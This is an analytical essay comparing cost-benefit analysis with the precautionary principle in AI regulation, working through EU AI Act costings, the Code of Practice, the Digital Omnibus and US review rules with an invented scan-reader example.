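# Cost-benefit analysis and the precautionary principle in AI regulation

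## How each method reaches a decision

Cost-benefit analysis and the precautionary principle are two ways for a government to decide whether to regulate a danger that nobody yet understands well. In cost-benefit analysis, officials estimate the monetary value of all the gains and losses from a rule and its alternatives, then choose the option with the largest net benefit. The precautionary principle has a weak form, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against a serious harm, and a strong form, under which an activity should stop until somebody has shown it to be safe. Both methods developed in the regulation of pollution, medicines and food, and governments now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI).

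Much of the dispute concerns the burden of proof, which determines who must produce evidence and therefore who loses when there is none. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) contrasted American enthusiasm for cost-benefit analysis with European interest in the precautionary principle. In his example of genetically modified food, many Europeans argued that strict rules were justified because the consequences were uncertain and real harm was possible. Many Americans answered that the likely benefits far exceeded the likely harms. The two official procedures are nonetheless more similar on paper than the dispute over food suggests.

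### Cost-benefit analysis in Washington

The American procedure rests on the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993). The White House's *Executive Order 12866* (2025), as amended that February, keeps the same opening statement of purpose. Under President Clinton's 1993 order, an agency that plans a significant rule must send the draft and an assessment of its costs and benefits to a review office inside the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). For the largest rules, chiefly those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, the agency must also quantify the costs and benefits of the rule and its feasible alternatives as far as it can, and explain why it prefers its own plan. The agency presents all this in an impact assessment.

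OMB set out the working method in Circular A-4 (2003). *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, OMB's primer on the circular, starts with the need for the rule. The agency has to name the problem, such as a market in which buyers cannot judge a product's safety, and check whether existing regulation helped cause it. The agency then sets a baseline, which describes the world without the rule. If most hospitals would test a new device anyway, for example, the agency can credit a testing rule only with testing at the remaining hospitals. Next, the agency identifies alternatives, including economic incentives, better information for buyers, and no regulation at all.

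Pricing is the contentious step. A lower risk of death has no market price, so agencies infer one from what people accept or pay for small changes in risk. In Sunstein's example, workers who face an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year earn on average $600 more for it. Together, 10,000 of these workers receive $6 million for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $6 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was using about $6.1 million at the time; American regulators now use about $10 million. Agencies also use surveys that ask people what they would pay to avoid an illness or save a coral reef. The EPA combined evidence from wages, prices and surveys to arrive at $260,000 for a case of chronic bronchitis and $83 for a lost day of work.

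Costs usually come early and health gains late, so analysts discount future sums to their present value. Circular A-4 asks for results at 3 and at 7 percent a year. A benefit of $1,000 twenty years from now is worth about $550 today at 3 percent and about $260 at 7 percent. The choice of rate alone can determine whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs when the benefits are slow to arrive. Analysts then subtract costs from benefits, and agencies should pick the option with the largest net benefit unless a statute requires something else.

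Agencies may not ignore effects they cannot price. President Clinton's 1993 order treats hard-to-quantify effects as essential to consider, and it counts fairness and the distribution of gains as part of net benefit. Under Circular A-4, analysts should describe such effects and, where they could be important, run a break-even analysis to find how large the unknown benefit would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. The legal test leaves room for these effects because it requires a reasoned determination that the benefits "justify" the costs, whereas President Reagan's 1981 order, which Clinton revoked, used the word "outweigh". Sunstein notes that one can let the calculated total decide, treat it as a presumption that large gains to poor people, for example, could rebut, or treat it as one consideration among several. The 1993 wording seems closest to treating it as a presumption.

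### Precaution in Brussels

The EU's governing treaty mentioned the precautionary principle once, for the environment, and did not define it. In April 1999 the Council of member states' ministers urged the European Commission to write guidelines. The Commission responded with its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). This guidance, which does not alter the law, extended the principle to human, animal and plant health.

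Before officials can invoke the precautionary principle in this sense, they must identify a potentially dangerous effect and obtain a scientific evaluation as complete as the data allow. The principle applies only if that evaluation leaves the risk uncertain because the data are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise. Officials should not use the lack of a proven cause, or of any figure for the probability of harm, to justify inaction, and they should consider a minority scientific opinion if the scientists who hold it are credible. Whether to act is then a political decision about how much risk a society will accept. They may decide to do nothing, pay for research or warn the public.

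Precautionary measures must meet several conditions, including some that concern cost. A measure must be proportional to the chosen level of protection and must not aim at zero risk, although a total ban may sometimes be the only possible response. It must treat like cases alike and resemble existing measures in comparable fields where the data are complete. Officials must compare the overall cost of acting and of not acting, over the short and the long term, and should include an economic cost-benefit analysis where one is appropriate and possible. They also consider matters such as public acceptance, and they give the protection of health more weight than economic considerations. Measures are provisional but have no fixed expiry date. They last as long as the science remains incomplete and the risk too high, and officials must review them as new results come in.

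The last condition concerns who must produce the evidence. European law requires drugs, pesticides and food additives to be approved before sale, and treats them as hazardous until their makers have done the necessary scientific work. Where no approval procedure exists, users or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. The European Commission allows a precautionary measure to shift the burden of proof to the producer case by case, but not as a general rule.

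Precaution as the Commission defines it includes weighing costs. It still differs from the American procedure in that a regulator may act without estimating the probability of harm, and health takes priority over money when the two conflict.

### An invented example

Suppose a regulator is considering pre-market trials for an AI tool that reads medical scans. The case is invented, and so are its numbers. The trials would cost $200 million. At $10 million per death avoided, the rule breaks even at 20 deaths. Now suppose the tool is good, and that while the trials run, 15 patients die whose tumours it would have caught. The rule then has to prevent 35 deaths to be worth having. In general,

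$$D^{*} = \frac{C}{V} + L$$

where $D^{*}$ is the break-even number of deaths, $C$ the cost in money, $V$ the value of a statistical life and $L$ the lives that the rule itself costs.

The formula can be adjusted for delayed benefits and unknown probabilities. If the prevented deaths would have come ten years after the money was spent, a 7 percent discount rate raises the number needed to justify the spending from 20 to about 39. If a defective tool would kill 400 patients and the trials would certainly expose the defect, spending $200 million on them is justified once the chance of a defect exceeds 5 percent. Counting the 15 deaths from delay, which occur only if the tool is sound, raises that threshold to about 8.4 percent.

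Cost-benefit analysis can also take some account of unpriced effects. If the trials would prevent 30 deaths, five short of break-even, the regulator has to judge whether the effects left out of the sum, such as patients' trust or fair treatment of groups for whom the tool works badly, are together worth at least $50 million. That is still a judgement, but a much smaller one than the regulator's original question.

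The example also shows how the Commission's priority for health could change a decision. If that priority were absolute, regulators would ignore the $200 million and count only the 15 lives against the trial, so a trial that prevented 25 deaths would pass in the EU but not in the US. The Commission asks only that health be given greater weight, so the European threshold would lie somewhere between 15 and 35 prevented deaths. The 15 lives would still count against the trial, because the priority for health applies to them too.

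Real cases are rarely this clear. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) describes the dispute over arsenic in American drinking water, where a stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year. In the worst case, the old limit was killing more than 100 people a year, but by another estimate the new limit would save as few as six. At today's value of $10 million per life, the new limit would again have to save about 20 people a year to break even. That number falls within the range of estimates, so the calculation doesn't settle whether to adopt the limit.

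### The paralysis objection

That article also contains the objection, which Sunstein developed at length in the book *Laws of Fear* (2005), that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because it forbids every course of action, including inaction. Sunstein takes the principle to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. The model for this principle is the Wingspread statement of 1998, in which a meeting of environmentalists put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

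The principle forbids both releasing the scan-reading tool untested and requiring trials first. Releasing it untested might kill patients through missed tumours, and nobody has shown that it won't. Requiring trials might kill 15 patients through delay. Sunstein gives the similar example of "drug lag", in which long testing protects people from bad medicines but also keeps good ones from them. Bans can also create risks through substitutes. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and the replacements for asbestos carry risks of their own.

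Even the money is a hazard on this view, since poorer people die younger. Sunstein cites estimates that regulation costs one life for every $7 million spent, or every $15 million, or every $50 million, and vouches for none of them. On the lowest, $200 million of trials might cost nearly 30 lives. (A cost-benefit analyst should not add these to the 35, because the $200 million is already in the sum. Under a principle that ignores money, lives are the only form in which the cost can appear at all.)

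Even if the strong principle forbids everything, Sunstein thinks people find it usable because they see only some of the risks. Losses hurt more than missed gains of the same size, so a patient harmed by the tool counts for more than one the tool would have saved. People tend to think of nature as benign, so a death from an undetected tumour seems like nobody's doing. They judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and a misdiagnosis by a machine makes the news. They focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. They also look at one problem at a time, so they miss a rule's effects elsewhere in the system. In the example, nearly all of these tendencies lead people to count the deaths from release and miss the deaths from delay.

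A defender of the strong form can reply that the principle governs new activities, and that a regulator who demands a trial is not proposing a new activity. This reply keeps the principle logically consistent, but the defender still has to explain why 15 deaths from delay should count for less than 15 from a faulty tool, and the principle's wording gives no reason.

The better reply is that the objection does not apply to the weak forms of the principle. Sunstein agrees, calling them "unobjectionable and important" and setting them aside. The best-known weak version, from the UN's Rio Declaration of 1992, covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage and calls only for cost-effective measures. The Commission's guidelines are also weak, since they require officials to account for the harm that acting would cause. But they include one strong form, the approval systems for drugs and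 pesticides, to which the drug-lag argument fully applies.

Sunstein also concedes that officials may ignore harms that will appear only after they have left office, and that people are often too optimistic about small risks. In those cases, the precautionary principle may be a useful corrective in practice, whatever its logical faults.

### What the sums leave out

Defenders of precaution argue that cost-benefit analysis gives too little weight to whatever it cannot price. The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling made this case in their book *Priceless*, which Sunstein reviews at length. They first argue that the wage studies reveal little about what safety is worth to workers, because many workers do not know the risks they run or have no better job to go to. Some studies find that non-union workers get almost nothing extra for dangerous work and that Black workers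 get much less than white workers, but surely no regulator should conclude that their lives are worth less. The studies also measure only what people would pay to protect themselves, and a parent might pay far more to protect a child.

Ackerman and Heinzerling also object to treating risks as equal whenever they cause the same number of deaths. People mind a risk more when it is involuntary, unfamiliar or unfairly distributed, and Ackerman and Heinzerling consider this reasonable rather than an error. They also object to discounting lives, because lives, unlike money, cannot be invested to earn interest. At a 7 percent discount rate, preventing 1,000 fatal cancers twenty years from now counts the same as preventing 260 today.

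Sunstein accepts that cost-benefit analysis has limits. Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so it is an unreliable guide when a rule would protect poor people, and what people choose as consumers may differ from what they would endorse as citizens. Sunstein also accepts that the method fails under Knightian uncertainty, when nobody can assign probabilities, and that regulators might then do better to guard against the worst case, a rule called maximin. Sunstein still wants regulators to count costs and benefits, because without some sense of them they are guessing.

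This seems right but incomplete. Break-even analysis answers part of the criticism because it requires somebody to defend a total value for the unpriced items. It does not address the complaint about whose wages set the price of a life, because the analysis starts with a $10 million figure that already reflects those wages.

### Two ways to be wrong

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), Kim Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, tries to combine cost-benefit analysis and the precautionary principle in one calculation. Kaivanto models a regulator who can make two mistakes, blocking a harmless product or allowing a harmful one. Concern about allowing harmful products leads to the precautionary principle, while concern about blocking harmless ones leads to its rival, the innovation principle. Under this rival principle, which European industry has promoted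 since 2013, regulators should take full account of how a rule affects innovation. Kaivanto claims that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible because the same model can produce both.

The model comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study decisions on noisy evidence. The regulator sees a test result. Harmful products tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, and $d'$ measures how far apart the two groups lie, in standard deviations. To minimise the expected cost of mistakes, the regulator should block when the result is more than $R$ times as probable from a harmful product as from a harmless one, where

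$$R = \frac{P(\text{harmless})}{P(\text{harmful})} \times \frac{\text{cost of wrongly blocking}}{\text{cost of wrongly allowing}}$$

and each cost is the extra cost compared with the right decision in the same circumstances.

If $R$ is very small, practically any result would justify blocking the product, so the regulator should block it now rather than wait. If $R$ is very large, practically no result would justify blocking it, so the regulator should allow it now. For values in between, the result could change the decision, and Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

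How small is very small depends on $d'$, which is the most interesting part of the model. Take the scan-reading tool again. Wrongly holding it back for trials costs $350 million, that is, the trials plus 15 lives. Wrongly releasing it costs $3.8 billion, that is, 400 lives less the price of the trials that would have saved them. If "practically any" means 99 results in 100, and the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the model gives these thresholds for the chance that the tool is defective:

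| Quality of the evidence ($d'$) | Allow at once below | Wait and monitor between | Hold for trials at once above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% and 61% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 2.5% and 25% | 25% |
| 0 (tests reveal nothing) | 8.4% | no such range | 8.4% |

Weaker science leaves less room for waiting. In the bottom row, the model reduces to the break-even calculation and gives the same 8.4 percent. Kaivanto applies that row to politics. When people stop trusting the experts, they behave as if $d'$ were zero, and then even a slight difference in how they rate the two errors leads one camp to demand a ban and the other to demand no rules at all.

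The strong forms of the precautionary principle do not fit the model because they in effect assign an infinite cost to one of the errors, so no evidence or benefit could change the decision. If both errors have an infinite cost, the ratio of their costs is undefined, which is Sunstein's objection expressed mathematically.

Waiting still favors one side, however, because the tool is either in hospitals or out of them in the meantime, and whoever wants to change that default bears the burden of proof. Kaivanto proposes a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with limits on time and scale, which keeps the loss from either error small while the regulator learns. A sandbox works best for a product with a known use, like the scan reader. The harm from wrongly allowing a general-purpose AI model depends on everything its users might do with it, including malicious ones. Because nobody can list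 all those uses, Kaivanto concludes that such models fall outside what this theory of sandboxes can support.

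## Where precaution and cost estimates enter the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers both tools with a known use, like the scan reader, and general-purpose models. It bans a few practices outright, sets requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, requires disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most other AI systems alone. Recital 26, which explains this design in the preamble, calls it "a clearly defined risk-based approach" and does not mention precaution, so any argument that the Act is precautionary has to rest on what its rules do.

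### The 2021 impact assessment

The Commission began much as an American agency would, by comparing alternatives. In the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021), officials considered five options. Their highest estimates of the total cost by 2025 were as follows:

| Option | Compliance | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | €0 to €3 billion | none |
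| Separate rules for particular sectors | no estimate | no estimate |
| Binding rules for high-risk uses | €100 to €500 million | about €100 million |
| The same, plus voluntary codes for other AI (chosen) | the same, and up to €3 billion if all other AI joined | slightly above €100 million |
| Binding rules for all AI | about €3 billion | €1 to €3 billion |

Officials expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to count as high-risk. Extending the rules to the rest would have cost billions more. The Commission reasoned that it would also have done less to reduce discrimination, because the extra systems were not the dangerous ones.

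For a single high-risk system with an assumed development cost of €170,000, the Commission put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 and an outside check at €3,000 to €7,500. The compliance estimate started at about €29,300, or 17 percent of the development cost, made up of €2,763 for data, €4,390 for documentation, €3,627 for information to users, €7,764 for human oversight and €10,733 for robustness and accuracy. The Commission dropped robustness and accuracy on the grounds that a competent company already makes sure its product works, and human oversight on the grounds that the user, not the supplier, pays for it. It then cut the remaining €10,800 by about a third to account for work that companies would do anyway.

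Measuring costs against a baseline means excluding what firms would spend without the Act, which justifies leaving out robustness. The omission of oversight is harder to defend, because a cost-benefit analysis should count a cost whoever pays it. The Commission's totals also omit oversight.

The European Commission gave no figures for the benefits. A table attached to its *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) lists reduced risks to safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable". It lists greater trust and wider use of AI as "not directly quantifiable", meaning that calculating them would take far more data or many assumptions. If compliance and verification together cost €600 million, the top of the range, the rules would have to prevent harm worth about €1.30 for each of the EU's 450 million residents to break even. Even without figures for the benefits, it is possible to judge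 whether the rules would do that.

The Commission did not weigh costs against benefits in one hypothetical case. Recruitment software would be profitable only if its maker did not have to prevent it from discriminating against women, and the Commission accepted that the right to equal treatment would prevail over the lost business. Its 2000 Communication on the precautionary principle gives health a similar but less absolute priority over economic considerations.

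The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first draft in December 2020. It complained that officials had described the legal form of the options but not their content, had given no firm reason for choosing the four practices to ban, and had not substantiated the list of high-risk systems. It also could not tell whether fixed costs would shut small companies out of the market. The Board approved a revised draft in March 2021, but it still found the cost figures poorly justified and asked why they differed from those in the study the Commission had ordered. The deductions described above account for much of the difference.

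### The €31 billion estimate

In July 2021, Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, estimated that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. Mueller wrote the report for the Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) also published it, warning that the estimate left out deterred investment in start-ups, slower digitisation and the emigration of entrepreneurs.

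The figures came from the Commission's supporting study, and the researchers at the Brussels think tank CEPS who had led that study objected. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), they guessed that Mueller had multiplied the full 17 percent by an upper forecast of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. They appear to be right, since the higher of the two forecasts in the Commission's assessment totals €182 billion over those years, and 17 percent of that is €30.9 billion.

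But the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems. CEPS assumed that these were a tenth of all systems, which would reduce the €31 billion estimate to about €3.1 billion, before deducting work that companies already do. Mueller counted 35 percent of sectors by value as high-risk, but even that share of AI investment would give only about €11 billion. The 35 percent share is also too broad, because the Act covers particular uses within a sector. In education, for example, the proposal covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission called the €31 billion estimate "flawed", while the Center stood by it.

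The €31 billion estimate is wrong by roughly a factor of ten, but Mueller had a better case on small companies. A provider of a high-risk system needs a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for design, testing and record-keeping. Mueller estimated that compliance would cost a small firm that needs one up to €400,000 in total. CEPS replied that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain, and that a firm which already has one avoids most of this. Even the lowest set-up cost exceeds the €170,000 that the Commission assumed for developing the AI itself, so the Board's worry about small firms was justified.

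None of these cost estimates covers the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which Parliament and the Council added during the negotiations, after the Commission had done its assessment.

### Who has to prove what

Legislators decided in advance which practices to ban, so a company cannot get permission for a prohibited form of social scoring by showing that its product does no harm. An authority that wants to stop the product only has to show that it fits the legal description. This is stricter than even the strong precautionary principle, because only an amendment can lift the ban.

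A newer ban relies more on evidence. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added the ban to the Act, systems built to generate such material are illegal outright. An ordinary image generator is illegal if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Adequate safeguards match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the output, so in practice the provider needs evidence that they work.

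For high-risk uses, the provider must show before sale that the system meets the requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. This resembles the approval of medicines, except that most providers check their own compliance. An outside assessor is required mainly where product law already requires one, and for some biometric identification. The scan reader would probably need an outside assessor, as many medical devices do, but a program that ranks job applicants would not.

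Two rules lighten the provider's burden. First, a system built to official European technical standards is presumed to comply unless an authority shows otherwise. Second, a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the high-risk list. The provider must document that assessment before sale and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning. In 2026, the European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI inside a product performs a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property.

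In a regulatory sandbox, the company and the authority produce the evidence together. In 2020, the Council asked that sandboxes always respect the precautionary principle. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, existing law still applies inside the sandbox, and a company that discovers a serious risk must fix it immediately or suspend the system. Each member state should have at least one sandbox running by August 2027.

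The Act shifts the burden of proof furthest for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations) to train it, so regulators do not first have to show that the particular model could cause harm. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (CSET, 2025). A provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to substantiate the argument.

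### Precaution in the Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how a provider should carry out these duties, so in July 2025 the Commission released a voluntary code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Recital (g) of its Safety and Security chapter explicitly addresses the precautionary principle. Companies that sign the code recognise the principle's important role, particularly for systemic risks where the lack or quality of data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". That condition is very close to the one in the Communication of 2000.

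Under recital (g), signatories should take account of current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. Suppose a company's current model gives no useful help to someone designing a pathogen, but each version has come closer than the last. The company should list that risk now. A related measure requires it to estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest risk tier any of them has reached so far. Precaution here is a modest duty to look ahead and does not by itself prohibit anything.

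Under recital (c), scrutiny and documentation should be proportionate to the risk, so a company can spend less effort on smaller dangers. This is compatible with the other recital, which lengthens the list of dangers to examine.

A different part of the chapter sets the rules that can stop a model. The company defines tiers of risk, measured mainly by what a model can do, and decides in advance which risks it will accept. It then estimates the probability and severity of each harm, either in figures or in words such as "moderate", and adds a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. It may proceed only if the risks are acceptable, and it must send a detailed justification to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission.

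The company carries the burden of proof, but it also proposes the standard, whereas the Communication of 2000 leaves that choice to politicians. CSET points out that fixing thresholds in advance at least keeps a company from relaxing them just before a launch. It also regrets that companies have to publish summaries of their reports only in limited circumstances, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the thresholds are adequate.

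This is not cost-benefit analysis either, because Samwald and colleagues base the decision on evidence about risk and do not ask the company to show that a model's benefits exceed its expected harm. Even a very useful model should stay off the market if its risk is unacceptable, and a model with an acceptable risk may go on sale even if it is nearly useless.

Signing the Code does not shift the burden back to the regulator. Under the Code's text, signing is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act, although CSET described signatories as presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, limits this presumption to official standards, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

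### The Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. They were due on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and a year later for AI inside regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, signed on 8 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. Until the others appear, providers have to prove compliance with the remaining requirements without harmonised standards, the method the Act was designed around.

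The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) also promised savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but for a whole package that included changes to the rules on data and cybersecurity. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) picks out two of the AI items. Ending the duty to make sure that staff understand AI would save companies €222.75 million a year. Ending registration for providers who judge their own systems not to be high-risk would save €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total. Legislators kept both duties in a lighter form, so neither estimate applies to the law as adopted. They also gave all small and medium-sized firms a simpler way to set up a quality management system, previously open only to the very smallest firms, which partly addresses Mueller's complaint.

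The European Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment for the proposal. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes the changes as technical and says they would preserve the same protection of fundamental rights. The Jacques Delors Centre disputes this, arguing that the Commission claimed to have done a cost-benefit analysis but counted only the savings and did not consider what the people protected by the high-risk rules would lose from a delay. Under the Commission's own guidance, officials should weigh savings against lost benefits.

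This criticism seems largely right. In 2021 the Commission could not put a monetary value on the protection the Act would give, and it went ahead anyway. In 2025 it left the same protection out of the calculation, in effect counting it as zero. It could have done better with little effort. For the registration proposal, for example, it could have noted that the register is worth keeping if it helps authorities prevent €148,500 of harm a year. The Commission could fairly answer that delaying the rules gives up little protection, because they don't protect people very well without standards. That may be true, but it is a claim about costs and benefits that an impact assessment could have tested.

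### Is the Act based on risk?

Legal scholars disagree about whether the Act deserves to be called risk-based. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper supported by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, Ebers (2024) argues that it does not. Ebers objects that the Act lacks a risk-benefit analysis, relies too little on empirical evidence and sorts systems into closed, predefined categories. The Scrutiny Board's first opinion lends some support to the complaint about evidence. In the journal version, Ebers also calls the category of general-purpose models "inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach".

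The Act's training threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which measures neither the probability nor the severity of harm. But a regulator who lacks data on both has to use a proxy or wait, and precaution in the Commission's sense permits action in that situation. On this reading, the threshold is the Act's most precautionary feature, and Ebers criticises it as a departure from risk-based regulation.

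Teichmann (2025), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, takes a middle view that the tiers reconcile the precautionary principle with proportionality. Others think the balance is wrong, but in opposite directions. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, considers the primary reliance on risk a weakness and contrasts it with a broader test of whether a community finds an AI system acceptable. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus was "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time.

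On 16 November 2026, two groups that advise the Commission, the European Group on Ethics and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, issued a joint statement, published as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. Its abstract recommends a "proportionate, risk-based approach" and does not mention the precautionary principle. But the advisers also want stronger testing for deployments that are hard to reverse, and they call safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. Taken literally, this means that safety and security cannot be traded against cost, which is a stricter demand than proportionality.

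## How US policy on AI uses and avoids cost-benefit analysis

The main US federal guidance on regulating AI trades safety against cost. In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, which officials usually call M-21-06, Vought (2020) told agencies to aim for the largest net benefit when they regulate AI outside government. Russell Vought was then director of the Office of Management and Budget.

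### The 2020 memo

Under the memo, an agency first decides whether a federal rule is necessary. If it is, the agency follows the usual procedure under Executive Order 12866 and Circular A-4, with two additions for AI. It should assess the rule's effect on innovation and compare the AI system with whatever it replaces. If the AI lowers a risk that people already bear, regulations "presumably should permit that application".

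Suppose radiologists miss 50 of every 1,000 tumours and the hypothetical scan reader misses 40. Under the memo, the tool would presumably go on sale because it finds ten more tumours than the radiologists do, whereas a regulator who looked at the tool alone would see only its 40 misses. Vought also asked agencies to check whether AI changes the type of error. If the tool's 40 misses include many fast-growing tumours that a radiologist would have caught, more patients could die even though it misses fewer overall.

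Vought also warned agencies against "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". This rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle but leaves room for the weak one. Agencies may still set stricter requirements for riskier uses, and in an appendix Vought accepts that unknowns always create some risk. The burden of proof falls on the regulator, who has to establish the need for a rule before writing one. But the comparison with existing systems requires an error rate for the AI, and the memo does not specify who should measure it. A product that needs no approval before sale may be on the market without anyone having measured its error rate.

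The memo appears to still be in force but has had little visible effect. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, lists it as one of three guidance documents setting AI requirements for agencies. Agencies with power to regulate AI had until May 2021 to send OMB their plans for following the memo. In *M-21-06* (2021), the Department of Energy stated only that it had "no information" to give. GAO auditors found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the White House science office had never told agencies which of them the memo covered. They asked several departments for their overdue plans. By July 2025, Transportation had submitted one, but Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior had not.

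Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* raises the opposite worry, that the memo would deter too much regulation. The memo's ten principles, which include fairness and safety, looked like a checklist that an agency had to complete before it could regulate. The missing plans suggest that agencies mostly ignored the memo, though it may also have discouraged them from proposing rules, which would leave no record. A bigger limitation is that Vought wrote the memo for "narrow" AI, meaning systems that perform specialised tasks, and not for the general-purpose models at the centre of today's debate.

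### Regulatory review since January 2025

In January 2025, President Trump began changing how the government reviews all federal rules. Executive Order 14192 withdrew the Biden administration's 2023 revision of Circular A-4 and restored the 2003 text. The revision had lowered the main discount rate to 2 percent, and returning to 3 and 7 percent makes rules with delayed benefits look less worthwhile.

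In February 2025, Trump extended White House review to agencies that were historically independent of it (Lisa Robinson of Harvard, *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration*, The Regulatory Review). By itself, this change brings cost-benefit analysis to more of the regulators that deal with AI, such as the Federal Trade Commission.

Executive Order 14192 also created a second test. For each new regulation, an agency has to repeal ten existing ones, with savings that offset the new rule's cost, and keep its total under a cap. *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, from OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), explains how OIRA converts every cost and saving into an equal annual sum that lasts forever, using a 7 percent discount rate. A rule that costs $200 million every year counts as $200 million a year. A one-year delay that saves $200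 million once counts as only $14 million a year, so offsetting the rule would take about 14 such delays.

The scan reader's trials, which have a one-time cost of $200 million, would also count as $14 million a year. The agency could require them only after saving at least that much by repealing ten other rules. It would need the same savings whether the trials prevented 25 deaths or 500, and any lives the ten repealed rules had been saving would not count either. Executive Order 12866 still applies, so in principle the trials would have to pass both tests.

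In *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) argue that the second test "effectively replaces" the first, leaving only a comparison of costs with cost savings. The article appeared in a magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually favours deregulation. Their evidence includes an October 2025 memo in which OIRA's acting head dropped requirements for analysis and shortened the review of deregulatory rules to 28 days, or 14 for rules that are unlawful on their face.

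Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA analyst, objects to the same memo in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*. OIRA used to have 90 days for a review, and Shapiro thinks the new limits leave it practically no time to examine the economics of a repeal. Agencies also no longer have to quantify some gains from deregulation, such as an increase in private freedom. Shapiro expects the habit of skipping analysis to spread, because a future president who favours regulation now has little reason to demand detailed analysis of strict rules.

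In January 2026 the EPA applied a similar approach to a new rule. Fraas and colleagues report that the agency estimated what limits on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines would cost businesses but declined to put a value on the health benefits, because the estimates were uncertain. The EPA thus left a harm out of the total because it was uncertain, which is the opposite of precaution.

The administration does have a case. OIRA points out that analysis under Executive Order 12866 covers one rule at a time, while the new order covers the combined cost of all rules. A hundred rules might each pass a cost-benefit test and still overwhelm a small company together. A cap also gives an agency a reason to spend its allowance on the rules that achieve the most per dollar. And an agency cannot keep a rule that Congress never authorised, however large its net benefit.

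Agencies did not meet the old standard either. Robinson writes in The Regulatory Review that only about half of major rules have estimates of both benefits and costs. *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025) lists possible reasons, including missing data, too little time and fear of undermining the president's preferred policy.

The cap is easier to defend than the repeals. An agency under a cap can still rank new rules by their expected benefits. But when it chooses which old rules to repeal, it cannot tell from the savings alone whether a rule was wasteful or had benefits worth ten times its cost.

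### A costed AI rule in California

At the state level, the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decision-making technology, such as software that decides who gets a loan or a job, did go through a full costing. The rules let consumers ask how a business uses the software on them and opt out. The same package requires some businesses to conduct cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments. It took effect in January 2026, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from January 2027.

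California requires a detailed assessment for any rule with an economic impact above $50 million. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that the first draft of the California Privacy Protection Agency's rules would initially cost businesses $3.5 billion. They expected the draft to reduce investment by $31 billion and employment by 98,000 jobs at first, before the gains overtook the losses. The agency (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024) estimated that the benefits would average almost $19 billion a year over ten years.

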